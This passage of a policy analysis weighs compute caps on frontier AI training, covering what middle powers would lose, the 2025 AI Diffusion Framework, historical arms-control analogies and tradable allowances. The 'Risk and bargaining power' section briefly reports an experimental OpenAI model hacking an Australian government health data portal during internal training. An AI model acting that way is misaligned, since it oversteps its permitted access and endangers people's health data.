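The leaders would have a stronger commercial motive during a plateau. They would save billions by forgoing training runs that would barely improve their products, and few customers would leave as a result. Subscribers would also have a weaker case in court, because they would struggle to show that a faster race would have given them much better models.

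## What middle powers would give up

Most middle powers would give up little at first under a compute cap near the frontier, because their developers train models with far less compute than it would allow. For example, Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* that by July 2026 the Indian government had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time to AI projects. If all the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, that time would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single training run at a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 75 times as much.

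A much lower cap could affect India immediately. The largest language model Kumari lists, from the start-up Sarvam, has 105 billion parameters. If Sarvam trained it on as much text as Meta used for Llama 3, training took up to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over nine times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sarvam may have used far less, but even a run a hundredth of that size would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

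### The option to lead

A compute cap at the frontier would mostly limit what a middle power could do later. A uniform ceiling would let its developers match the leaders' largest training runs but never exceed them, while a standstill would prevent them from even matching those runs.

The option is worth most to countries with a serious AI developer. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei* puts the funding for Mistral's expansion at €3 billion. That would cover a $1.4 billion training run at 10²⁷ FLOP, if Mistral could get the chips, but probably not the research behind the run, which needs much more compute.

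Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reed (2026) that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years and 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to stay at the frontier. Europe, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford that together. But Leicht doubts that any government would pay for a speculative project with no clear business case, especially when the US government could withhold both the chips and the American coding agents that developers now rely on. He thinks the project probably won't happen, so a cap would mostly take away an option that middle powers are unlikely to use.

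A uniform ceiling might even make the option cheaper. Leicht expects his estimate to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, presumably because the frontier keeps moving. Under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest run would still take about 320,000 H100s for ninety days, but that is roughly a tenth as many chips as Leicht's project would use, and they are older chips. A developer that now trains at 10²⁵ FLOP and triples its compute each year would reach the ceiling in 4.2 years. Without a ceiling, it would fall further behind a leader whose compute kept growing faster.

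### Risk and bargaining power

Middle powers also bear risks from training runs they have no say in. In September 2026 it emerged that an experimental OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health data portal during internal training, according to CNA's *'Neither feasible nor desirable'*. Leicht argues that countries without frontier models will, by default, get all of AI's risk and very little of its benefit. A cap at the frontier wouldn't have protected Australia from that model, which already existed, but it could delay more capable ones.

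The effect on bargaining power is harder to judge. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting...* advises allied democracies to bargain on the basis that the United States needs them to beat China. If the two countries agreed to stop racing, the United States would need its allies less, and they could ask for less in return for their help.

But middle powers might lose that bargaining power in the race anyway. Leicht points out that a lead of a few months in research hardly matters while a new product takes two years to reach the market. It would matter much more if AI sped up manufacturing, because the leading country could then turn each discovery into the next one sooner. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that even if progress plateaus before AI can automate its own research, middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate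 large parts of the economy. A training cap wouldn't prevent that, since companies could do it with models they already had.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have divided the world into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. It is the nearest thing to a test of how states react to being placed below the leaders, though it didn't cap training runs or limit the United States.

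| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies and chip producers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit for companies based there |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | The equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and more for approved companies |
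| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's aim as keeping the second tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP. The chip limits alone wouldn't have done that, because a country that pooled its whole allowance could have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model in about two months. A company with special approval could have built up 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in ninety days. However, approval required meeting strict security conditions, cutting supply links with China, and getting four American departments to agree. American companies also had to keep at least half their AI compute at home and no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

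CSIS thought countries would resent being ranked more than they would resent the size of the caps. Few second-tier countries were likely to build a frontier model, but CSIS saw a large difference between "you were never going to win anyway" and "you are not allowed to try". It predicted that governments would comply publicly and complain privately. They might then work together on less advanced chips and software, or turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Malaysia had the most to lose immediately, because its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

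Another problem, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, was that the tiers split the European Union's single market. Germany was in the first tier and Poland in the second, although companies in both countries are supposed to trade on equal terms. Rhodium Group expected diplomatic trouble if governments came to see access to compute as a right, and thought other countries might bring competition cases against a system that favoured American cloud companies.

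The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. It said it was concerned about limits on some member states, and that selling chips to all of Europe was in America's own interest. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. CSIS had expected the new administration to keep and extend the rule. Because it was rescinded, CSIS's longer-term predictions were never properly tested.

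Rhodium Group more accurately predicted that Washington would strike separate deals with individual countries. The Emirates became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data centre programme. According to Chatham House, they gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for investment and privileged access to American AI. So a state may accept a lower place if it gets enough in return and negotiates the terms itself. The framework also offered second-tier countries little protection from dangerous AI, so the reaction to it may overstate how much they would resist a uniform cap meant to provide that protection.

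### Indian and European positions in 2026

No middle-power government appears to have taken a public position on compute caps. Several did respond to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, mostly by arguing that their own countries shouldn't slow down.

In *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (Press Trust of India, 2026), anonymous officials in India's IT ministry said that because India was "not at the frontier", it had no reason to pause its research. They took the safety concerns seriously and were tightening the rules on reporting incidents. A compute cap set far above the level of India's work wouldn't require India to stop that work, so by the officials' reasoning, India could easily accept one.

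India's stated priority is access. Communications minister Jyotiraditya Scindia wants affordable AI and would measure its success by how much it helps farmers, doctors and teachers, according to Open Magazine's *Digital Divide Must Not Become an AI Divide* (2026). Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian policy institute, told CNA that for most Indian workers "the risk is too little diffusion, not too much". If a cap delayed better models from abroad, India would lose out too, even though no Indian developer came near the limit. The loss would be smaller during a plateau, because the delayed models would be little better than existing ones.

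European policy is less settled. mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026), an Armenian-language report from Brussels, describes a shift among EU leaders from building frontier models to using them. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in mid-September that Europe does not need to develop frontier technology to get the most out of it. If that became settled policy, Europe would give up very little under a cap at the frontier. But in November the German government published a plan to help establish at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030, according to DCNews' *CEO-ul unei companii AI avertizează*.

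Neither the French nor the German government welcomed a slowdown. In stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch*, French finance minister Roland Lescure says the calls for a slowdown come from the top of the class and would force everyone behind to slow down too. The German government took the warnings "very seriously" and wanted international cooperation on oversight, but it rejected a halt because Europe needed further progress to secure its digital sovereignty. Like the Chinese complaint, Lescure's objection applies much more to a standstill than to a uniform ceiling.

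Mistral has gone further than either government. It accused American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance, according to *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American lead "not extremely large" and expected his next model to narrow it considerably (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). As in Gan's formulas, a follower that expects to catch up in a race has less reason to accept a cap.

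Mensch also argues that Europe can't count on access to foreign models, because the United States or China might restrict their export. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his warning that a Europe without frontier models would get the "leftovers". A cap wouldn't remove this dependence, but while it lasted, it could keep Europe's own models from falling further behind. European developers would still have to win customers. The German search engine Ecosia dropped Mistral for Chinese models and, according to DCNews, halved its costs while getting better results.

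### Chip suppliers with a veto

A few middle powers could block some kinds of cap by refusing to help enforce them. MIRI, the institute where Scher works, describes in its *Summary* of the draft treaty how concentrated the supply of AI chips is. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japan is another major source of chip-making equipment.

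These four states couldn't stop the United States and China from agreeing to cap their own training runs. But a limit on world chip production, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, would fail if the suppliers kept selling to anyone who could pay. The Netherlands probably has the strongest veto, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Taiwan's factories are just as important, but Taiwan would find it hard to refuse Washington because it depends on American protection against China.

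The Dutch and Japanese governments have already resisted American pressure. Rhodium Group reports that they restricted sales of spare parts and upgrades to China, but as of early 2025 they let their companies service machines installed there. The companies argued that if they stopped, Chinese engineers would take over the work and China would become self-sufficient sooner. Rhodium Group thought this exception seriously weakened the American strategy.

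This kind of veto has limits. Under a December 2024 rule, the United States claims control over chip-making tools built anywhere in the world if they contain even one American chip. Washington can also threaten tariffs or withdraw security cooperation. Over time, the superpowers could build their own versions of what they import, so the suppliers' leverage is probably greatest now.

### Proposals for a middle-power coalition

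*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers use their combined weight to start an agreement without either superpower. Its starting point is the same team's argument, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, that middle powers can neither compete in a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. Each might otherwise have to ally with one superpower and hope that the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI and still respects its ally's sovereignty. The team calls this strategy "Vassal's Wager".

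Under the proposal, members would accept inspections and limits like those in the draft treaty. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, the members would escalate together from export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right to use force in self-defence.

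The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. The European Union and India together have slightly more than a fifth of each, so they could start it by themselves, and their coalition would include the Netherlands, where ASML is based. MIRI also argues that a coalition can work without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. As the coalition grew, trade restrictions would make staying outside more expensive, until a superpower might gain more by joining than by racing.

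Members would have to restrict imports of AI models from the start, while the United States and China stayed out of the coalition. This would be difficult for India and the EU institutions, which currently plan to benefit from AI largely by using models built elsewhere. The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time. Leicht expects it to respond to a European frontier project with tariffs or cuts in intelligence sharing, and it would be at least as tempted to use them against a coalition trying to stop American AI. By the proposal's own account, even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach.

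The case for making these sacrifices depends on AI becoming powerful enough for one country to dominate the rest or for everyone to lose control of it. A long plateau would make both outcomes look less likely, so governments would have little reason to risk a trade war over them.

India could try a less confrontational approach through BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China but not the United States. The group's leaders met in New Delhi in September 2026 and called for AI access, safety and cooperation, but not for any restraint on frontier development. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) thinks India should have used the meeting to argue for a temporary, verifiable pause and for countries outside the frontier to have a say in it. Under this proposal, the governments would agree on capability thresholds that trigger more testing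 or a halt. MK adds that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead.

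## Terms that have won or lost the consent of weaker parties

The fear that a pause would preserve the leaders' position is much older than AI. Governments that started out unequal faced it and still reached agreements on battleships, missile launchers and refrigerants. On plutonium, the country that was behind has blocked negotiations for years, with an argument very like the Chinese complaint about compute caps.

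### The ban on producing fissile material

The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would stop states from producing more plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons but would leave their existing stocks alone. Negotiations need the consent of all 65 members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and Pakistan has withheld its consent since 2009.

Pakistan's ambassador told the conference that his country could not accept a treaty that would "freeze existing asymmetries" with India, according to a meeting summary by UN Geneva (2010). *Playing the Nuclear Game* (Mian and Nayyar) quotes an earlier ambassador's refusal to "freeze inequality". He objected even to the word "cut-off", because it implied that only future production would stop.

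The size of the inequality depends on whether civilian stocks are counted. By Mian and Nayyar's figures for 2009, Pakistan had enough material for about 100 simple weapons and India had enough for about 140. But India also had almost seven tonnes of plutonium from power reactors, enough for perhaps 700 more weapons if it chose to make them. So Pakistan was mostly worried about what India could do with its civilian plutonium. A Chinese official could have the same worry about American chips that now serve customers.

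Pakistan's *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015) calls a production ban "cost-free" for the states with the largest stocks, which had already stopped production voluntarily. It instead proposes leaving the material in existing warheads alone and shrinking other military stocks through "mutual and balanced reductions" that correct the asymmetries. It also proposes a treaty of limited duration, renewable only by consensus. In 2006, Pakistan had asked the states with the largest stocks to move first.

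Pakistan's objection may not be only about stocks. *Pakistan and the FMCT* (2012), in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, points out that Pakistan would hate to reveal its own stocks, let alone allow foreign inspectors to verify them. In *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*, a 2011 interview in *Arms Control Today*, Ambassador Zamir Akram was asked why Pakistan wouldn't freeze a gap that it expected to widen. He said it first needed enough material for a credible deterrent. Under Gan's formulas, a follower that expects to fall further behind should welcome a freeze, but Akram cared more about having a minimum amount of material than about a particular ratio.

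In 2008 the main nuclear exporters had exempted India from their restrictions on civilian nuclear trade. Akram also said Pakistan would start negotiations if it got the same exemption, even without a clear promise on stocks. Nayyar replied in a letter in Arms Control Today, *Pakistan's Conditions for an FMCT*, that this might bring negotiations without ending production, because Pakistan could drag out the talks while it kept building up its stocks.

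The exporters never met that condition, and in 2025 Pakistan again told the United Nations that a ban on future production alone was a "non-starter". India and Pakistan are both still producing material for weapons, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, a panel of independent nuclear experts. India's stock of reactor plutonium has grown to about ten tonnes. Its plutonium for weapons was below one tonne at the start of 2025, less than the 1 to 1.5 tonnes that Mian and Nayyar had expected by 2020. Pakistan's refusal has left it free to keep producing, but has not reduced the Indian stock it complains about.

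The case also looks much like a cap offered during a plateau. The biggest nuclear powers had so much fissile material that more was of little use to them, while Pakistan still gained from every kilogram. Compute could divide leaders and followers in the same way. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP lowers a follower's loss by 0.061, while going from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ lowers a leader's by only 0.021. A standstill that blocked both steps would therefore deny the follower about three times as much improvement.

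The comparison fails over time because chips and models go out of date within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands, so a ban on producing it preserves a stockpile almost indefinitely. The consensus rule in Geneva also lets Pakistan veto a ban. Few followers could veto a compute cap, though China could in practice.

### The 5:5:3 ratio for battleships

The five largest naval powers agreed in 1922 to abandon their building programmes for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure and got 60%, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size allowed.

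Japan had good reasons to accept. An arms race would have strained its economy, and America could have outbuilt Japan. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, which would make it less of a threat in the Pacific. Outside the ratio, the United States and Britain also promised not to fortify new bases across much of the western Pacific, so a fleet 60% the size of America's gave Japan more than 60% of America's naval strength near Japan.

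Japanese negotiators asked for 70% again in 1927, this time for smaller ships, according to EBSCO. The 1922 treaty had not limited the number of cruisers, so the navies had started competing to build those instead. By the 1930s Japanese militarists saw the treaty as a sign of weakness. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave when the treaty's first term ended two years later, and then demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. Its delegates walked out of talks in London on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were calm about it because they were sure they could win an arms race.

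The ratio therefore lasted about fourteen years, a fairly long time for an agreement that gave one party a lower status. A ratio more favorable to Japan might not have lasted longer, since the army and navy officers who gained power in Tokyo in the 1930s wanted to expand in Asia and disliked limits of any kind.

Japan could tolerate the naval ratio because it needed to be strong only in its own waters, and distance weakened the American fleet before it got there. Under a compute ratio, distance would not protect a follower with 60% of the leader's compute, because a model in California can attack a server in Shenzhen as easily as one in Nevada.

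### SALT I and the demand for equal ceilings

In 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had been building faster, so the freeze left it with more launchers, about 2,358 to America's 1,710.

The Nixon administration accepted the lower number because the United States was ahead in weapons the freeze didn't count. It had more long-range bombers and had begun to put several separately targeted warheads on each missile. It had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators pointed to American aircraft based in Europe and to British and French submarines, so each side could produce a count in which it was behind.

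Many senators focused on the number of launchers. Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that any later treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet ones. Two years later, at Vladivostok, the two governments agreed to limit each country to a combined total of 2,400 launchers and bombers. They wrote equal ceilings into the SALT II treaty of 1979, though the Senate never ratified it. Even a country that was ahead overall couldn't easily defend a lower limit at home. A follower's government would find that harder still, because critics who said the country was behind would be right.

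Both sides kept adding warheads during the freeze, much as navies had turned to cruisers. A cap that counts only pretraining would similarly leave the later stages of training uncapped.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but they can't count the operations in a training run that way. Second, a few hundred more launchers mattered much less once each country could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, and nobody knows of a level of AI capability that would make a country safe in the same way.

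### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use at the 1986 level and then halve it. The same rule would have been much harsher for developing countries, which used few CFCs in 1986 and expected to buy many more refrigerators. The protocol therefore let them delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year.

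China and India stayed out anyway. They objected to paying Western companies for substitutes to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In London in 1990, the members created a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of switching. They gave it $160 million for three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries had phased out almost all their CFCs by 2010.

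Besides offering money, the protocol encouraged countries to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those outside it. But China and India knew about those restrictions in 1987 and still refused, so the fund probably made a difference.

Of the four cases, this is the most encouraging for followers, but it is a poor match for compute in two respects. Developing countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators, but nobody can offer followers a harmless substitute for large training runs that produces equally capable models. CFCs also damage the ozone layer gradually, so ten more years of light use by poor countries did limited harm, whereas one sufficiently dangerous model could do all its harm at once.

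### Equal ceilings with time to catch up

A uniform ceiling at the frontier addresses the complaint that followers must stay where they are, and any government can defend an equal limit at home. The leader gives up its future advantage in the size of training runs but keeps its chips, methods and customers, so offering the ceiling is a fairly small concession. It could fail if a follower couldn't get enough chips to reach the ceiling and came to see the equality as a formality.

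If regulators later lower the ceiling, followers could ask for a grace period like the Montreal Protocol's and meet each new limit some years after the leader. This would be risky because regulators might have lowered the limit after models above it turned out to be dangerous, and followers could still legally train such models during the grace period. Extra time is safer for other duties, such as registering old chips or setting up audits.

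### Tradable allowances

Trading allowances could help parties that complain of a poor share, especially countries that have no use for their allowance. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes such a system, modelled on emissions trading. It aims to save energy and help smaller companies, so it would limit the electricity used for inference but not for training. A public body would give large AI companies free allowances each year. Companies could sell or save any they didn't need and buy more if they ran short, and any company that exceeded its allowances would pay a heavy penalty.

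They describe two ways to hand out allowances. The first is by past use:

A = γH

Here A is a company's allowance, H is its past use, and γ is a fraction below 1. Bornstein and Bedi prefer a benchmark:

A = O × B × C

In this formula, O is the number of operations the company performs, B is the power an efficient company would need for each operation, and C is an adjustment that could, for example, penalise monopolistic behaviour. They reject equal allowances as unfair to a company like OpenAI, which serves hundreds of millions of users.

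A follower could reasonably object to the benchmark because each company's allowance grows with its own output, so a leader that expands gets more. The total isn't fixed either, because a company that exactly meets the benchmark receives enough for everything it already does. The scheme rewards efficiency but only loosely limits computation.

Their mathematical model is more useful for this purpose. Each company chooses how much computation x to use and how much allowance y to sell (y is negative if it buys), so as to maximise

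−x^(−k) − ax + by

The first term stands for the model's loss, k sets how quickly loss falls with more computation, a is the cost of each operation, and b is the price of an allowance. The best choice is

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

The company's allocation doesn't appear in this formula because using even a free allowance means giving up the money from selling it. A larger allocation therefore changes how many allowances a company buys or sells, but not how much it computes. With k at 1 and both a and b at 0.01, a company uses 10 units without the system and 7.1 with it. If it starts with 10 allowances, it sells 2.9 and ends up better off than with no cap. If it starts with 4, it buys 3.1 and ends up worse off than with no cap.

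A leader and a follower would see the same effect on a larger scale. In an invented example, they receive 100 allowances a year between them, and each allowance sells for $100 million. The leader has done 90% of the computing so far. It earns more from each allowance than the follower does, so after trading it uses 70 and the follower uses 30.

| Allocation | Leader starts with | Follower starts with | Trade | Use after trading |
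|---|---|---|---|---|
| By past use | 90 | 10 | follower pays leader $2 billion for 20 | 70 and 30 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | leader pays follower $2 billion for 20 | 70 and 30 |

Compute use is the same in both rows, but equal allowances make the follower $4 billion a year better off and cost the leader the same amount. Allowances based on past use cost the leader much less and can even earn it money, so a leader that proposes trading will probably also propose basing allowances on past use.

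The result depends on companies caring only about their own profits, but rivals in a technology race often care about each other's strength too. A leader might therefore refuse to sell allowances at any price. Allowances based on past use would then work as a standstill, with the follower stuck at 10. Equal allowances protect the follower better because it still has 50 if nobody trades.

Trading can also defeat the purpose of a cap. If ten developers may each train one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the leader buys all ten rights, it can train a single model with 10²⁷ FLOP. Regulators could let developers trade yearly compute allowances, but would need a separate limit on each training run that no developer could raise by buying allowances.

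### Chips and models in return for compliance

Akram's offer suggests that access can matter to a follower as much as the limit itself, though he admitted that Pakistan cared more about the principle of equal treatment with India than about the practical benefits. China's complaints in 2026 were largely about chips, so an American promise to sell chips to China if it complied with a cap would have some of the same appeal.

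If the United States sold chips to China, it would lose much of its advantage in everything the cap leaves out, and China would keep the chips already delivered if the agreement collapsed. Nayyar's warning also applies, since a follower might take the chips and stall on inspections. The United States could reduce that risk by selling in instalments, each after a successful inspection, much as the Montreal fund paid for conversions project by project. Chips suit this method better than an exemption from nuclear trade rules, which Akram compared to toothpaste that can't be put back in the tube. Because the latest year's chips make up more than half of all AI computing power, a buyer that loses access to new chips falls behind quickly.

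The same leverage would worry China. After Nvidia's unexplained halt in November 2026, Beijing could fear that shipments would stop again once China had opened its data centres. The agreement would need to specify which violations justify a halt and who decides whether one has occurred.

Middle powers complain more about access to models. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one inducement to join their treaty. Leaders could go further and guarantee every member the use of their best existing models at a published price. This might bring in revenue, but leaders would lose the power to withhold a model in a dispute, and more users could distil it. Leaders could also easily break the promise, because they can switch off a service in an afternoon. Keeping a copy of the weights in a jointly guarded data centre on the follower's territory would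 make access harder to cut off, but it would also make the weights easier to steal.

### Limits on total capacity

Competition moved to cruisers after the 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, and to multiple warheads after the 1972 arms agreement limited missile launchers. A cap on training runs alone would probably likewise move competition to experiments and inference, where the leader's extra chips count most. A limit on total computing capacity would answer weaker parties' complaint about those chips only if it narrowed the gap. A freeze at present levels would make the complaint worse.

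The leader would give up more under this term than under any other. If the United States has seven times China's capacity, an equal limit at China's level would idle six-sevenths of American chips. A limit in the naval ratio of 5 to 3, with American capacity held at its current level, would let China grow a little over fourfold. Washington would find that easier to accept than switching off its data centres, although it would still lose most of the advantage its export controls exist to protect.

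American leaders once offered to destroy hardware on this scale. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference with an offer to scrap 30 capital ships, built or under construction. But Congress was reluctant to pay to build and man more battleships, whereas the owners of AI chips would fight to keep them because they earn money. A capacity limit could also fail because of smuggled chips unknown to inspectors, which would favour whichever side had hidden more.

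### Leaders stopping first

Hughes said what America would give up before he asked Britain and Japan to make cuts, although his offer depended on their agreement. Industrial countries went further under the Montreal Protocol and cut their use of CFCs years before developing countries had to. A leader that stops first counters the suspicion that it only wants others to stop. Stopping first is also close to what Pakistan asked of the states with the largest stocks.

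Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much of its lead a leader would lose by halting. If the leader is six months ahead and a follower would need twelve months to catch up with a halted leader, the follower closes about two-fifths of the gap in the first three months. A short halt therefore gives up a large share of the lead for its length, and the follower could keep the gain and refuse to sign.

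A leader could limit the loss by announcing that it will resume on a fixed date unless others join. It would also have to halt an activity that inspectors can observe. Followers would give it little credit for pausing large training runs if its researchers kept testing new methods on the freed chips.

### Expiry and review dates

A limited duration, which Pakistan requested, would address the fear of being second forever. The leader would give up hope of a permanent advantage, but by Fearon's argument it may get a deal sooner.

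If a compute cap has an expiry date, the parties can also prepare to race as soon as it ends. Chips would pile up beforehand, and each party could prepare its largest training run for the day after. The record is mixed. Japan left the naval treaty when its first term ended, but when the SALT I freeze expired in 1977, the American and Soviet governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated. Renewal by consensus, which Pakistan wants, is the riskiest form for a safety agreement because any one member could end the limit by voting no.

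The Montreal Protocol has no end date. Its members review the science at least every four years, and they used the early reviews to turn a 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out. They can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone. Since 1990 that vote has also needed a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

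A compute cap would need a similar amendment rule, since regulators might have to lower the cap every year as algorithms improve. Pakistan would require consensus for amendments as well, which would let one member keep the cap too high to restrain anything. Requiring separate majorities of leaders and followers would give followers a real say without giving each of them a veto. This would work less well in an agreement with only two members, because both governments would have to consent to any change.

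### What flat returns do to the price

During a plateau, leaders would give up less by accepting some of these terms, mainly those that concern training. If a run ten times larger hardly improves a model, a leader loses little by accepting an equal ceiling or by stopping first. Leaders would also give up less by guaranteeing access to existing models, because followers would soon have models nearly as good.

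A leader would probably still lose a lot by giving away chips during a plateau. Inference would stay useful even if returns to training were flat, and a leader that could no longer win with larger models would depend more on running many copies of the ones it has. It would therefore be most reluctant to share chips or accept a limit on total capacity, the two terms that address China's strongest complaint about a uniform ceiling. How much the leader would give up by agreeing to equal tradable allowances would depend on what they covered. Training allowances would lose value, so it could give them away with little loss, while inference allowances might become worth more.

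Concessions that give up little would also be less convincing. Pakistan dismissed the production ban because the ban's main supporters had already stopped producing, and a follower could dismiss a leader's offer to halt training runs it no longer wanted for the same reason. During a plateau, an offer that included chips would be better evidence of good faith, because the leader could still use them.
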